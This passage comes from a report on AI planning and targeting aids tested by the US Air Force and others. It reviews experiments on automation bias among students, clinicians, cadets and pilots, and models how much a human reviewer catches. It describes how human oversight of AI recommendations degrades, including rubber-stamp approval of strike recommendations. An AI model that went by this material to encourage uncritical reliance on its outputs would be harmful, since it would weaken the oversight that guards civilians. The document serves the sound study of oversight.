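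This preparation limits how far the result applies, because information about enemy forces doesn't arrive in tidy spreadsheets and a headquarters at war may have no time to clean it up. But stress, unfamiliar problems and forgotten details are normal in war, so a test without them would have overstated how well people plan in those conditions. DASH 3 is good evidence that well-prepared software can draw up workable plans from a small, clean set of facts faster than people who are new to the problem. It is much weaker evidence about how the software compares with experienced planners working on familiar tasks.

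An older experiment made a fairer comparison. CADET, a planning aid from the early 2000s, produced battle plans for five scenarios taken from US Army exercises. According to *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* (2016), the researchers gave CADET's plans and those written by human staff the same visual style, then assigned them at random to nine serving officers for grading. The officers graded the two kinds about equally. CADET's plans took about 20 minutes, while the human ones took about 16 person-hours. The result is less dramatic than 97 against 48, but it is easier to trust because the officers could not simply favour plans that looked human or modern.

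DASH 3 also did little to test the weakness that Claude had described two months after DASH 2. The simulation could not fully include weather, so the organisers added it by hand, telling the crews that an airfield had closed or a flight was delayed. Finney told SIGNAL Media, in *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*, that weather was a key focus, while Ohlund said it was not a primary one. Either way, a score of 97 percent in that setting gives little assurance that the software would have accounted for a cloud between a heat-seeking weapon and its target.

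A commander most needs to know how good the plans are after a person has used the software. Elizabeth Frost, a research psychologist who worked on the experiments, predicted in Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools* that teams of people and machines would outperform either alone. The published DASH 3 scores cover machine plans and human plans but include no separate score for plans that people selected or corrected with the software's help.

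Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use. Generating courses of action is only one of the 13 steps his team considers necessary for an executable plan.

### Three hundred options per problem

Two of the companies in DASH 2 each generated more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70 percent of those 300 are valid, 90 are invalid, compared with nine if 97 percent are valid.

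The 70 percent rate comes from one company's weapon-matching tool in DASH 2, and the 97 percent rate comes from the best system for writing whole courses of action in DASH 3. The company with the 70 percent rate may not have been one of the two that generated 6,000 solutions, so the example shows how much work a reviewer could face but does not describe any one product.

Even at the better rate, a person would have a lot to check. Twenty problems in an hour allow three minutes for each, or 0.6 seconds for each of the 300 options. At ten seconds per option, checking a single problem would take 50 minutes. Higher accuracy cuts the bad options from 90 to nine, but finding them takes almost as long, and people easily miss rare errors.

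In practice, the battle manager doesn't read all 300 options. The software ranks them according to the commander's intent, and he looks at the first few. If he reads ten, and the errors are spread evenly through the list, he will see about three bad options per problem at the 70 percent rate, or about one bad option in every three problems at the 97 percent rate. That is manageable, but the ranking largely determines the decision, because he will never see a better option in 40th place. If the ranking doesn't account for something important, such as a nearby hospital, all ten options may have the same flaw.

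Ohlund described this change by distinguishing a human in the loop, who helps to create the decision, from a human on the loop, who receives options that the computer has already prioritised and "will then just make some final decisions". By the usual definitions, the second person is still in the loop, since nothing happens until he approves, but Ohlund's wording reflects how much smaller the job has become.

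### Why operators came to trust the tools

Many operators arrived at DASH 3 sceptical, and Henley reports that their trust rose steadily as they used the tools. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen said she had doubted that software could help with something so difficult and nuanced. She found that the tools were easy to use and saved time, and she called some of their plans "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good foundation.

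Nguyen's trust in the software was partly well founded. She had looked at the plans closely enough to see that they were incomplete, and she treated them as drafts. An officer who expects to supply the missing fifth of a plan is trusting the software about as much as it deserves, or fairly close to it. She will have more trouble when a plan looks finished but has a hidden flaw, as with the infrared weapon.

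Ease of use and saved time are weaker grounds for trusting a tool, since one that is easy and fast to use can still be wrong. Developers had also changed the software at the operators' request. Through that process, the operators may have learned its faults or simply grown fond of it. Officers who receive the finished product will not have had the same chance to learn where it fails.

Seven teams built tools for DASH 3, presumably of unequal quality, so the Air Force could have tested whether operators trusted the accurate tools more than the inaccurate ones. If trust rose equally for all of them, it came from familiarity. The public accounts include only a general rise in trust and a few quotations that the Air Force's public affairs staff selected.

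### Longer chains in 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force connected the three decisions in an experiment called MASH, the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint. One tool recommended options for dealing with a target, the next ranked the weapons or other capabilities for carrying them out, and the last added the supporting forces. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* describes an "orchestrator", software from the Air Force Research Laboratory that passes data between the companies' tools.

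Errors can build up along such a chain. If each of the three tools were right nine times in ten, and their errors were independent, all three would be right about 73 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Later tools might catch some earlier mistakes but make others harder to notice, since a wrong choice at the first step looks more convincing once it comes with escorts, fuel and a timetable.

Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier, and could now finish five or six in the same time, although the team had also had a week of practice. Frost reported a marked increase in both the number and the quality of plans in the second week. But the Air Force has published no error rate for MASH. The data analysis was still under way when DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) appeared, and the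 early trends Ohlund described concerned speed and the number of viable options.

MASH's organisers asked the battle managers to stress-test the software's logic and report its limits to the developers, which is a much better habit to teach than acceptance. The shared interface may work against that habit, because the screen looked the same whichever company's software was running. This makes the system easier to learn, but it also removes a cue that could help users trust a reliable tool more than an unreliable one.

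Another DASH followed in July 2026. The tools again recommended actions against targets and generated courses of action, according to a caption in Henley's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (U.S. Air Force, 2026). A Space Force officer led the crew, and the organisers changed the rules of engagement during the scenario. Researchers collected data on the operators' workload. Frost said that a well-designed team of people and machines could free up mental capacity, though operators would not necessarily use it to examine the plans. The article gives no figures for accuracy or errors, but the organisers intend to move tools that succeed in these experiments to the classified networks that crews would use in a war.

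Ohlund wants future experiments to present ambiguous problems that have no perfect answer. These will be harder to score, because experts may disagree about which of two workable plans is wiser, whereas a judge can easily fail a plan in which an aircraft runs out of fuel. The simulations also leave out much of the confusion of war. On 30 November 2026 Eliahu Niewood, who heads the Air Force's studies and analysis office, said the service was already using AI tools to explore courses of action, but did not really know how to include the fog of war in its wargames, even for its own side. He suggested that AI imitations of commanders and operators might help (Losey, 2026, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*).

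### Starsage, an AI battle manager on the radio

The DASH tools give a battle manager options, while Raft AI's Starsage takes over some of the battle manager's conversation with pilots. The Air Force and Navy tested Starsage with F-16s, F/A-18s and F-35s during a joint exercise in August 2025. Fox News' *Fighter pilots take directions from AI in Pentagon’s groundbreaking test* describes the sequence, relying largely on Raft AI's chief executive, Shubhi Mishra.

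1. The pilots checked in with Starsage and confirmed that they were following the mission plan.
2. Starsage compared their reports with a simulated sensor feed and the day's tasking order, and announced that enough aircraft were airborne to begin.
3. Later the pilots asked for a threat assessment. Starsage replied with a "picture call", a short description of the enemy's formation, and reported a single group of five aircraft.

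A human battle manager monitored each scenario, and pilots could tell Starsage to call him. Despite the headline, the AI never orders a pilot to attack in the exchanges Fox News describes, which consist of information and a check on numbers. But if there had been a second enemy group and Starsage had left it out, a pilot who trusted the call would have planned his attack around only five aircraft. Neither Raft nor the military has published how often the picture calls were right, and a simulated feed is probably cleaner than real radar in a battle.

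Mishra's main argument for Starsage is that each pilot can have his own, whereas one human battle manager serves several pilots. Pilots would not have to wait for an answer, but the human monitor would have to follow several conversations at once and would be less likely to hear a wrong call in time to correct it. Mishra said humans should always be in the loop for life-or-death decisions. A pilot who hears a picture call seconds before a fight still makes the final decision, but he may have little else to base it on.

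Raft has since moved into planning as well. In July 2026 it announced that the Space Force had chosen it to build a prototype battle management system in which AI agents help to develop courses of action, monitor the operation, detect departures from the plan and draw up a new one (Raft, 2026). An officer could then get from the same system both the plan and the warning that the plan is failing.

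## Why people follow wrong machine advice

People who act on wrong machine advice often have access to evidence against it. For example, an analyst who wrongly confirms that a water tanker is a missile launcher could have noticed the people queuing beside it with cans. Experiments with students, pilots and doctors suggest that this kind of mistake can develop in four steps.

1. *Attention moves elsewhere.* The analyst has other video feeds to watch. The software already scans this one, so he looks at it less often.
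2. *The recommendation becomes a shortcut.* Reading the label on the yellow box is quicker than working out from the picture what the vehicle is.
3. *He does not look for contrary evidence.* He could zoom in on the queue or check where the vehicle was yesterday, but he sees no reason to.
4. *Agreement feels like confirmation.* He glances at the video, sees a long vehicle with a cylinder on its back, and becomes surer of the label, although a water tanker looks like that too.

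### Students who ignored accurate gauges

The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested the early steps on 80 students at a basic flight simulator. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) treated their result as a warning about modern cockpit design. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment. The students followed a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker.

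Half of the participants also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response to each. The researchers warned this group that the aid could be wrong but said the gauges and map were always right. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six, although they could have caught each error by checking the gauges or the map.

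Even so, the aid raised the students' overall score from about 84 to 89 correct responses in 100. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) describes a similar pattern in healthcare, where decision support usually improves performance but people often fail to recognise the new errors it introduces. An organisation that looks only at the average will correctly conclude that the software helps, but may never examine what happens when it is wrong.

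Someone who follows a wrong instruction may have failed to check it, or may have checked and believed the machine anyway. To test which explanation was right, Skitka gave 70 other students a written scenario in which a computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges indicated a fire in the other. She told them how reliable each source was and asked which engine they would shut down. They generally followed the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that the students in the simulator had never looked at the gauges. The written test made good judgment easy, though, because it gave each source's reliability as a percentage, which cockpit instruments don't do.

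### Deferring to the machine with the evidence in view

Some people check a machine's advice and still defer to it. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) call this strong automation bias, and call the failure to check weak automation bias. As an example of the strong kind, they cite an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 cases, the experts replaced their own estimate with the machine's. The change improved 29 estimates and made 38 correct ones wrong.

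People can defer to advice simply because it is labelled as AI-generated. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a game in which players saw a partner's record and then decided whether to cooperate. Among players who thought their partner was very likely to let them down, 6 percent cooperated without advice, compared with 44 percent when advice labelled as AI-generated recommended cooperation. The same advice had no significant effect when it was attributed to a human expert.

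A sceptic could reply that deferring to a better judge is rational. Suppose an analyst answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90 percent of the time, the software does so 97 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Over 1,000 cases, they will disagree 124 times. The software will be right in 97 of those disagreements and the analyst in 27, so an analyst who always defers will make the right choice in 78 percent of them. But the analyst will also accept 27 of the software's 30 mistakes despite having first reached the right answer.

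An analyst can do better only if he knows when to give his own view more weight. Jovchevski and colleagues imagine a loan officer who knows that a scoring system was trained on data with too few gig workers, but still accepts its score for a gig worker because the system has usually been right. His general confidence in the system is reasonable, but he is wrong to extend it to this applicant. An analyst who sees the queue beside the tanker is in the same position, because he knows something about this vehicle that the software's average accuracy does not reflect.

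### When the machine agrees

People may follow wrong machine advice because it matches a mistake they have already made. *What's the Difference?* (2026) cites a pathology study that named this "false confirmation". Pathologists in the study held more firmly to a wrong estimate when the AI's recommendation matched it. The pilots at Telluride who received wrong advice about their flaps were in a similar situation.

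Two opinions are stronger than one only if they could easily have differed. A vision model learns from images labelled by analysts, so it may repeat their mistakes. When the model agrees with someone trained the same way as those analysts, it feels like a second opinion but adds little evidence that the judgment is right.

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's suggestion is a partial remedy for over-reliance. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 experiments with 19,774 participants. In one, people who saw the AI's suggestion before forming a view were more likely to follow it when it was wrong. In another, on medical diagnosis, doctors who decided first sometimes clung to their own answer when the AI contradicted it, and sometimes trusted the AI too much after it had agreed with them.

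A few of the experiments found no general automation bias. In one experiment on employment decisions, participants selectively followed the algorithm's advice when it matched their stereotypes about ethnic minorities. If that holds for targeting, an analyst who expects to find launchers in a district will question the software least when it labels something there a launcher.

### Why a reliable machine's rare errors are harder to catch

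The more reliable a machine is, the worse people tend to become at catching its remaining errors, a pattern known as the reliability paradox. Every check that finds nothing wrong makes the next one seem less worthwhile. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) quotes Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, who tested the company's driver-assistance system in 2016. McNeill wrote, "I got so comfortable under Autopilot that I ended up blowing by exits." He missed them because he was absorbed in emails and calls.

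After a run of good advice, people can quickly come to follow wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5 percent when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers fell from 79.7 percent to 19.8 percent.

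Another experiment that Romeo and Conti review varied the order in which people saw a system's strengths and weaknesses. Those who saw the strengths first relied on it more and made more errors, while those who saw the weaknesses first made fewer errors but underrated the system. Romeo and Conti also report that people transfer trust from one AI system to another more readily than from one person to another. Operators may therefore judge a new targeting tool by their experience with other AI systems rather than by its own performance.

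Rare errors are harder to catch, even for someone who is trying hard. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that people who searched images for a target missed a larger share of the targets when targets were scarce. Someone reviewing a machine's recommendations is searching for errors, which become scarcer as the machine becomes more accurate. At 97 percent accuracy, about one recommendation in 33 is wrong, and at 99.9 percent, one in 1,000 is.

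Yet a low opinion of the machine does not guarantee that people will check it, since they can know that it makes mistakes without suspecting one at that moment. Students in Skitka's study guessed that the aid was right about 82 percent of the time when it gave an instruction. It was actually right 94 percent of the time, but they still followed most of its wrong instructions.

### Workload, time pressure and fluent explanations

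Researchers long thought that automation bias arose mainly when people did several tasks at once. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) reviewed 40 studies and also found it in people with a single task, typically a diagnosis that was hard to verify. The review suggests that the bias depends on the mental effort a decision demands. If so, relieving analysts of their other duties will help only partly, because ambiguous images will still be hard to judge. The evidence is patchy, since few of the studies tested whether the bias was statistically significant against a control group. Contrary to its hypotheses, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found that neither interruptions nor more complex tasks increased errors from automation bias.

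The effort needed to correct a mistake also affects whether people follow wrong advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra work. A targeting analyst would face the same pressure if approving a recommendation took one click but rejecting it required a written reason.

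Findings conflict on whether time pressure makes over-reliance worse. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites one study in which people short of time depended more on automation and another in which they depended on it less. In the experiment with 28 pathology experts, time pressure did not make them follow wrong advice more often, but when they did follow it, their estimates suffered more. The pathology study of false confirmation found that effect weaker under time pressure. Perhaps people in a hurry have less time to absorb the advice as well as to check it.

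People in these experiments have at least some chance to check the machine's advice. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that someone who has an unreasonable workload and cannot realistically reach the contrary evidence is not showing automation bias. In 2009, Alberdi and colleagues objected that the word "over-reliance" encourages organisations to respond with training when the cause may lie elsewhere.

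Romeo and Conti conclude that explaining a machine's advice, a common remedy meant to help people spot bad advice, often makes the system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate. In one study, heatmaps that marked the suspicious part of a mammogram helped radiologists when the AI was right but encouraged over-diagnosis when it was wrong, probably because the radiologists looked at the marked area and neglected the rest. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment in which even an explanation of why an aid might fail raised participants' trust in it, although they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had.

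*Trusting the Tool* (2026), which reviews this research before testing whether language models over-rely on software tools, reports that explanations do reduce over-reliance when checking the machine's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. "Long chassis, cylindrical load, parked off the road" describes the tanker as well as it describes a launcher, so it doesn't help an analyst check the machine's answer. A link to the clearest ten seconds of video would be less persuasive but more useful, because the analyst could look for himself.

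Language models can produce a fluent reason for almost any recommendation. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which a language model's wrong advice misled physicians making diagnoses. The confident wording may have contributed, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that tested this directly.

### Shared responsibility

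A military can assign several people to review a recommendation. If three reviewers each independently catch half of the errors, only one error in eight gets past all of them. But reviewers who see the same label on the same screen are not independent, and each may assume that the others are checking.

Skitka compared students working alone with students working in pairs, in a study of 144 students. Both members of a pair were responsible for monitoring the instruments, although the "co-pilot" also had arithmetic problems to solve. The pairs made no fewer errors than students working alone, and adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions did not reduce errors either. In her first experiment, students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. Trained crews who know each other may do better than student volunteers,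 though Skitka says the bias also persisted in a parallel study of pilots in pairs.

Reminding people that they are responsible may not be enough to make them check a machine's advice. In *Check the box!*, an experiment on choosing job applicants with an AI dashboard, participants who had heard about possible system errors clicked on one set of detailed information about 22 times on average in the first task. Those told they were responsible for the decision clicked about 15 times, close to the control group's 12. Giving people a specific reason to check seems to work better than reminding them of a general duty to be careful.

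Majority votes can make rare errors harder to catch. In the image-labelling experiment, groups generally did better than individuals, but when only 10 percent of the images contained a target, groups missed more targets than individuals did. If each of three reviewers misses 60 percent of the errors, a majority vote will miss about 65 percent. A rule that lets any one reviewer stop a strike avoids this problem, but it also leads to more wrongly rejected recommendations.

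### A simple model of what the reviewer adds

A small model shows how these tendencies affect results. Let *p* be the machine's accuracy, *d* the chance that the reviewer catches a wrong recommendation, and *f* the chance that he rejects a right one. The team decides correctly if the machine is right and the reviewer accepts, or if the machine is wrong and the reviewer catches it. The probability of a correct decision is therefore

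*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*d*.

In an invented example, a machine's recommendations to strike are right 97 percent of the time (*p* = 0.97). A reviewer catches half of the wrong recommendations (*d* = 0.5) but also rejects 2 percent of the right ones (*f* = 0.02). Of 1,000 recommendations, 970 are right and 30 are wrong. The reviewer catches 15 of the errors but rejects about 19 of the right recommendations, so the team is correct 96.6 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for the machine alone.

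The reviewer still prevented 15 wrongful strikes, but he also rejected about 19 valid ones. His review does more good than harm if a wrongful strike is more than about 1.3 times as bad as a wrongly rejected one (19.4 divided by 15). Most people would put the ratio far higher when a strike might kill civilians, although a launcher that escapes can kill people too.

Now suppose that years of good advice have reduced *d*, the share of errors the reviewer catches, to 0.05, so that he catches only one or two of the 30. If he still rejects 2 percent of the right recommendations, his review does more good than harm only if a wrongful strike is more than about 13 times as bad as a missed opportunity. More probably, he has stopped examining anything closely, so *f*, the share of right recommendations he rejects, has fallen too.

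| Reviewer | *d* | *f* | Errors caught, of 30 | Right ones rejected, of 970 | Team accuracy | Cost ratio at which review pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 0.5 | 0.02 | 15 | 19.4 | 96.6% | 1.3 |
| Misses most errors | 0.05 | 0.02 | 1.5 | 19.4 | 95.2% | 12.9 |
| Approves nearly everything | 0.05 | 0.002 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 97.0% | 1.3 |

The reviewer who approves nearly everything has the best accuracy of the three, and lets through 28 or 29 wrongful strikes.

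The model can also be used to quantify the reliability paradox. Suppose an upgrade raises the machine's accuracy from 94 to 97 percent, halving its errors from 60 to 30 per 1,000. If the better machine makes the reviewer complacent and *d* falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the number of errors he misses hardly changes, from 30 to 28.5 per 1,000.

Measured values of *d* and *f* are scarce, and they vary with the task. *EduPanel* (2026) measured them for experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 44 percent of the planted errors and objected to 10 percent of the correct ratings. At those rates, a reviewer who checked 1,000 recommendations from a 97 percent accurate machine would catch about 13 errors and reject 97 correct recommendations. The review would do more good than harm only if a wrongful strike were more than seven times as bad as a missed opportunity.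 About a quarter of the outputs in that test were wrong, and reviewers who see errors less often may catch a smaller share of them.

The model covers only errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice. It leaves out targets that the software never flagged, because they are not among the 1,000 recommendations. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), an experiment with West Point cadets, also covers only errors of commission.

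## Experiments on soldiers, cadets and pilots

Most research on automation bias has used students, doctors or members of the public. A smaller number of experiments have used military tasks, such as identifying an aircraft, approving a strike or deciding whether to shoot, and most of these tested soldiers, cadets or pilots. The military experiments generally found less deference to machines than the civilian research suggests, although some of the apparent distrust comes from how the researchers counted it.

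### Friendly or enemy aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest of these experiments, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. The participants, who were civilians, looked at a picture of an aircraft and decided from its wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy.

1. Participants practised on five aircraft with no time limit and learned after each one whether they had been right.
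2. In ten test rounds they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer, and something hid part of the aircraft. In the five harder rounds, one of the identifying features was completely hidden.
3. An adviser then gave its own answer, and the participant could keep or change his. The adviser was either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and the researchers described it either as extensively tested or as still in testing.
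4. In about one round in nine no advice came, and the first answer stood.

People who knew a little about AI were the most open to its advice. Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's AI background using quiz questions, experience with programming and AI products, and general exposure to the subject. They estimated that people with the lowest scores changed their answer after AI advice 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent in the middle of the scale and 16 percent at the top. They compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate their own understanding. By this reasoning, people who have never dealt with AI are wary of it, those who have used a few applications trust it too easily, and experts know where it fails.

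A rate of 25 percent means more deference than it seems to. The researchers chose at random whether the AI's advice was right, so it contradicted the participant's first answer in only about half of the rounds. If people changed their answers only when the AI contradicted them, those in the middle of the scale did so in about half of those rounds. The rate also includes changes that corrected a mistake, so only part of the influence it measures is over-reliance.

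Horowitz and Kahn also made a comparison that comes closer to measuring calibrated reliance. Among people who had done badly during practice, they counted how many of the changes made on the AI's advice were corrections and how many were new mistakes. Only about half the changes were corrections among those with the least AI background, roughly what changing answers at random would have achieved, compared with nearly 70 percent among those with the most.

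The experiment is good evidence that beginners are at risk but much weaker evidence that experts are safe, because few participants were near the expert end of the scale. Three-quarters scored below about 0.31 out of 1, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly. It is also unclear what level of knowledge is most dangerous. In the unadjusted data, people changed their answers most often at around the average score of 0.22, but the coefficients of the fitted curve put the peak at about 0.42.

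The task was also too hard for most people. The average participant identified 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, while guessing would give 2.5. People who are guessing have little reason to prefer their own answer to anyone else's, so some of the apparent automation bias may have been sensible. People with perfect practice scores changed their answers about 20 percent of the time when advised by a well-tested AI and 16 percent when advised by one still in testing, while people with low scores treated the two alike.

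### West Point cadets and matched civilians

For *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of the easier rounds, and the civilians in 9.0 percent. A statistical model that adjusted for differences between the groups put the rates at 8.3 percent for the cadets and 18.2 percent for the civilians.

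The adjustment itself explains little of that increase. The lower rates are 3.9% for the cadets (20 errors in 516 rounds) and 9.0% for the civilians (143 in 1,592). Those totals appear to cover every easy round with AI advice, even when the advice was right, while the model included only rounds with wrong advice. About half of the advice was wrong, so the rates should roughly double, and they do (2 × 3.9 = 7.8 and 2 × 9.0 = 18.0). The higher rates better show how often people followed the AI when it was wrong. By either measure, the civilians followed wrong advice more than twice as often as the cadets.

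The same totals cause a bigger problem for the figures on algorithm aversion. The paper reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of rounds and civilians in 45.1 percent, and concludes that both groups were far more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. But it counts everyone who kept their answer after correct advice as rejecting that advice, including cadets who had already identified the aircraft correctly and then heard the AI agree with them.

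A rough calculation suggests that when cadets kept their first answer after correct advice, that answer usually matched the advice already. If the advice was correct in half of the 516 rounds, cadets kept their first answer in 229 of those 258 rounds. They had identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly. At that accuracy, their first answer would have been right in about 199 of the 258 rounds, leaving only about 30 real rejections. Time pressure probably made them less accurate in the test, but at 60 percent accuracy there would still be only about 74 real rejections. Both numbers are far below 229, so the experiment is weak evidence that cadets trust AI too little. The authors acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

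The finding that cadets follow wrong advice less often is better supported, but its cause is unclear. The paper suggests that military education and training in AI may have helped, and cadets did score higher on AI knowledge, familiarity and experience. But in the model, only membership of the West Point group predicted who would follow wrong advice. Those three measures did not, and neither did age, sex or skill in the practice rounds.

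The groups also differed in ways that the statistical model could not separate from the effect of being at West Point. The researchers surveyed the civilians in 2022 and the cadets three years later, after chatbots had become common and many people had seen them make things up. The researchers argue that the comparison still works because identifying an aircraft does not depend on technical knowledge. This addresses the concern that the task became easier, but not that people became more suspicious of AI. The civilians also came from nine countries, while the cadets were future officers who had volunteered through a course for a small number of bonus points. The cadets may have tried harder because the task was military. In practice the civilians got 52 percent right, barely above chance.

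Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, whether it was a human or an AI. The matched civilians barely distinguished between tested and untested advisers. In this experiment the adviser described as tested was wrong just as often, though asking how well a system has been tested is still a good habit. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now" (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026).

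Surveys of military attitudes suggest a similar mixture of enthusiasm and caution. Brookings' *Trust but verify* describes a survey experiment that varied nine attributes of AI-enhanced military technology to learn what makes service members willing to work with it. *What is Human in Judgment?* reports that in surveys by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, military respondents trusted AI in theory but had conservative views on how to use and oversee it. The cadets were likewise more excited about AI than the civilians but also more worried about its dangers, and more of them disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans. But surveys of attitudes are a poor substitute for observing behavior. In the West Point experiment, people's general trust in AI did not predict whether they would follow its wrong advice.

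### Human advisers and machine advisers

In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people changed their answers most often for a human analyst when the adviser was well tested, but more often for an AI than for a human when the adviser was still in testing. Two experiments on serving personnel found a clearer preference for humans.

In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. They rebuilt the interface and functions of a real AI targeting system, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes how participants judged intelligence from either the AI or human analysts about possible targets.

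Participants were less willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from the machine, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) reports that the researchers found no evidence of automation bias, and that more detailed information eliminated the gap between human and machine sources. The abstract claims only that explanations reduced the aversion. Shereshevsky argues that legal scholars have so often repeated the idea that officers act as rubber stamps that it risks becoming conventional wisdom without evidence. He also warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

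Slightly lower trust in machines could explain the pattern at high collateral damage, without any special fear of them, because a small difference in trust changes only the hard decisions. Suppose an officer thinks that a human analyst's target is genuine 95 percent of the time and a machine's 85 percent. If destroying a genuine target is worth 100 on an invented scale, a strike is worth 95 on average when the analyst proposed it and 85 when the machine did. The officer approves the strike if this value is greater than the expected harm to civilians. A strike with an expected harm of 20 passes in both cases, but one with an expected harm of 90 passes only if the analyst proposed it.

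The officer's caution is justified if the machine is less accurate than the analyst. If the two are equally accurate, he is making a mistake, but he may be trusting the analyst too much rather than the machine too little. The experiment compared approval rates for different sources, so it can show that people treated the sources differently, but not which source they judged correctly. A group could trust a machine less than it trusts human analysts and still trust the machine too much.

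Approval also depends on attitudes unrelated to the source of the recommendation. One reader of the paper, commenting on Schneier on Security, noted that men, political conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes. An army at war may contain more vengeful people than in peacetime, and they could approve more of the machine's recommendations without trusting it more.

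Officers who are more reluctant to accept each machine recommendation could still approve more strikes overall. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day. If officers approved 80 percent of the targets from the human-led process and 60 percent of those from the AI system (both rates are invented), they would approve 80 strikes a year with the former and 10,950 with the latter.

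*Confiance et biais d’automatisation* (Marchand, Maille and colleagues, 2024) describes a French experiment in which 37 student military pilots and 37 experienced fighter pilots and navigators chose directly between a human and an AI. The participants imagined flying a mission to attack ground targets close to friendly troops. A human controller on the ground and an autonomous AI drone each sent an aerial image of the supposed target, but the images showed different places. Participants had five seconds to choose one.

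A number beside each source gave its reliability as 20, 50, 70 or 90 percent. Each participant made 64 choices, four for every combination of the two sources' reliabilities.

| | Students | Operational aircrew |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the AI although the controller was more reliable | 24% | 11% |
| Chose the controller although the AI was more reliable | 37% | 28% |
| Chose the controller when both were equally reliable | 60% | 71% |

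When the two sources were equally reliable, the aircrew chose the controller 71 percent of the time, although Marchand and colleagues had expected this older, more experienced group to favour the AI. The students chose the controller 60 percent of the time, which was not statistically distinguishable from an even split. The difference between the groups could also have been due to chance.

Preferring the human doesn't reduce accuracy when both sources are equally reliable, since either choice is equally likely to be right, but it does when the AI is more reliable. In that case, the experienced aircrew did slightly better than the students, although this difference was also within the range of chance. Overall, the aircrew had a noticeable bias towards the human, but they paid more attention to the reliability figures than the students did and were better calibrated.

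Their bias may reflect experience rather than prejudice. The aircrew had flown real missions of this kind, and pilots on such missions often work with a controller, whereas the AI drone was part of an imagined future air force. A real controller can also answer a question or notice that friendly troops have moved. A single percentage doesn't capture these differences, and participants may have doubted that "70 percent reliable" meant the same for a colleague as for a drone.

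### Labels on a gunner's screen

The Australian experiments most closely resembled the situation of the analyst looking at a label on a yellow box. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, tested 81 trainee officers in 2024. Each trainee played a gunner using a remotely controlled weapon to protect soldiers on a reconnaissance mission 500 metres away. The trainees watched clips of about 20 seconds, each showing a person who might be a threat. They had to shoot if they positively identified hostile intent and otherwise hold fire.

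The person carried a rifle or a camera in one series of clips, and a gun or a phone in the other. A third of the clips had correct labels like those computer-vision software produces, a third had wrong labels and a third had none. The labels made no difference when 54 trainees watched clear footage. The researchers then darkened and blurred the clips for another 27 trainees, hoping that uncertainty would make the labels more useful.

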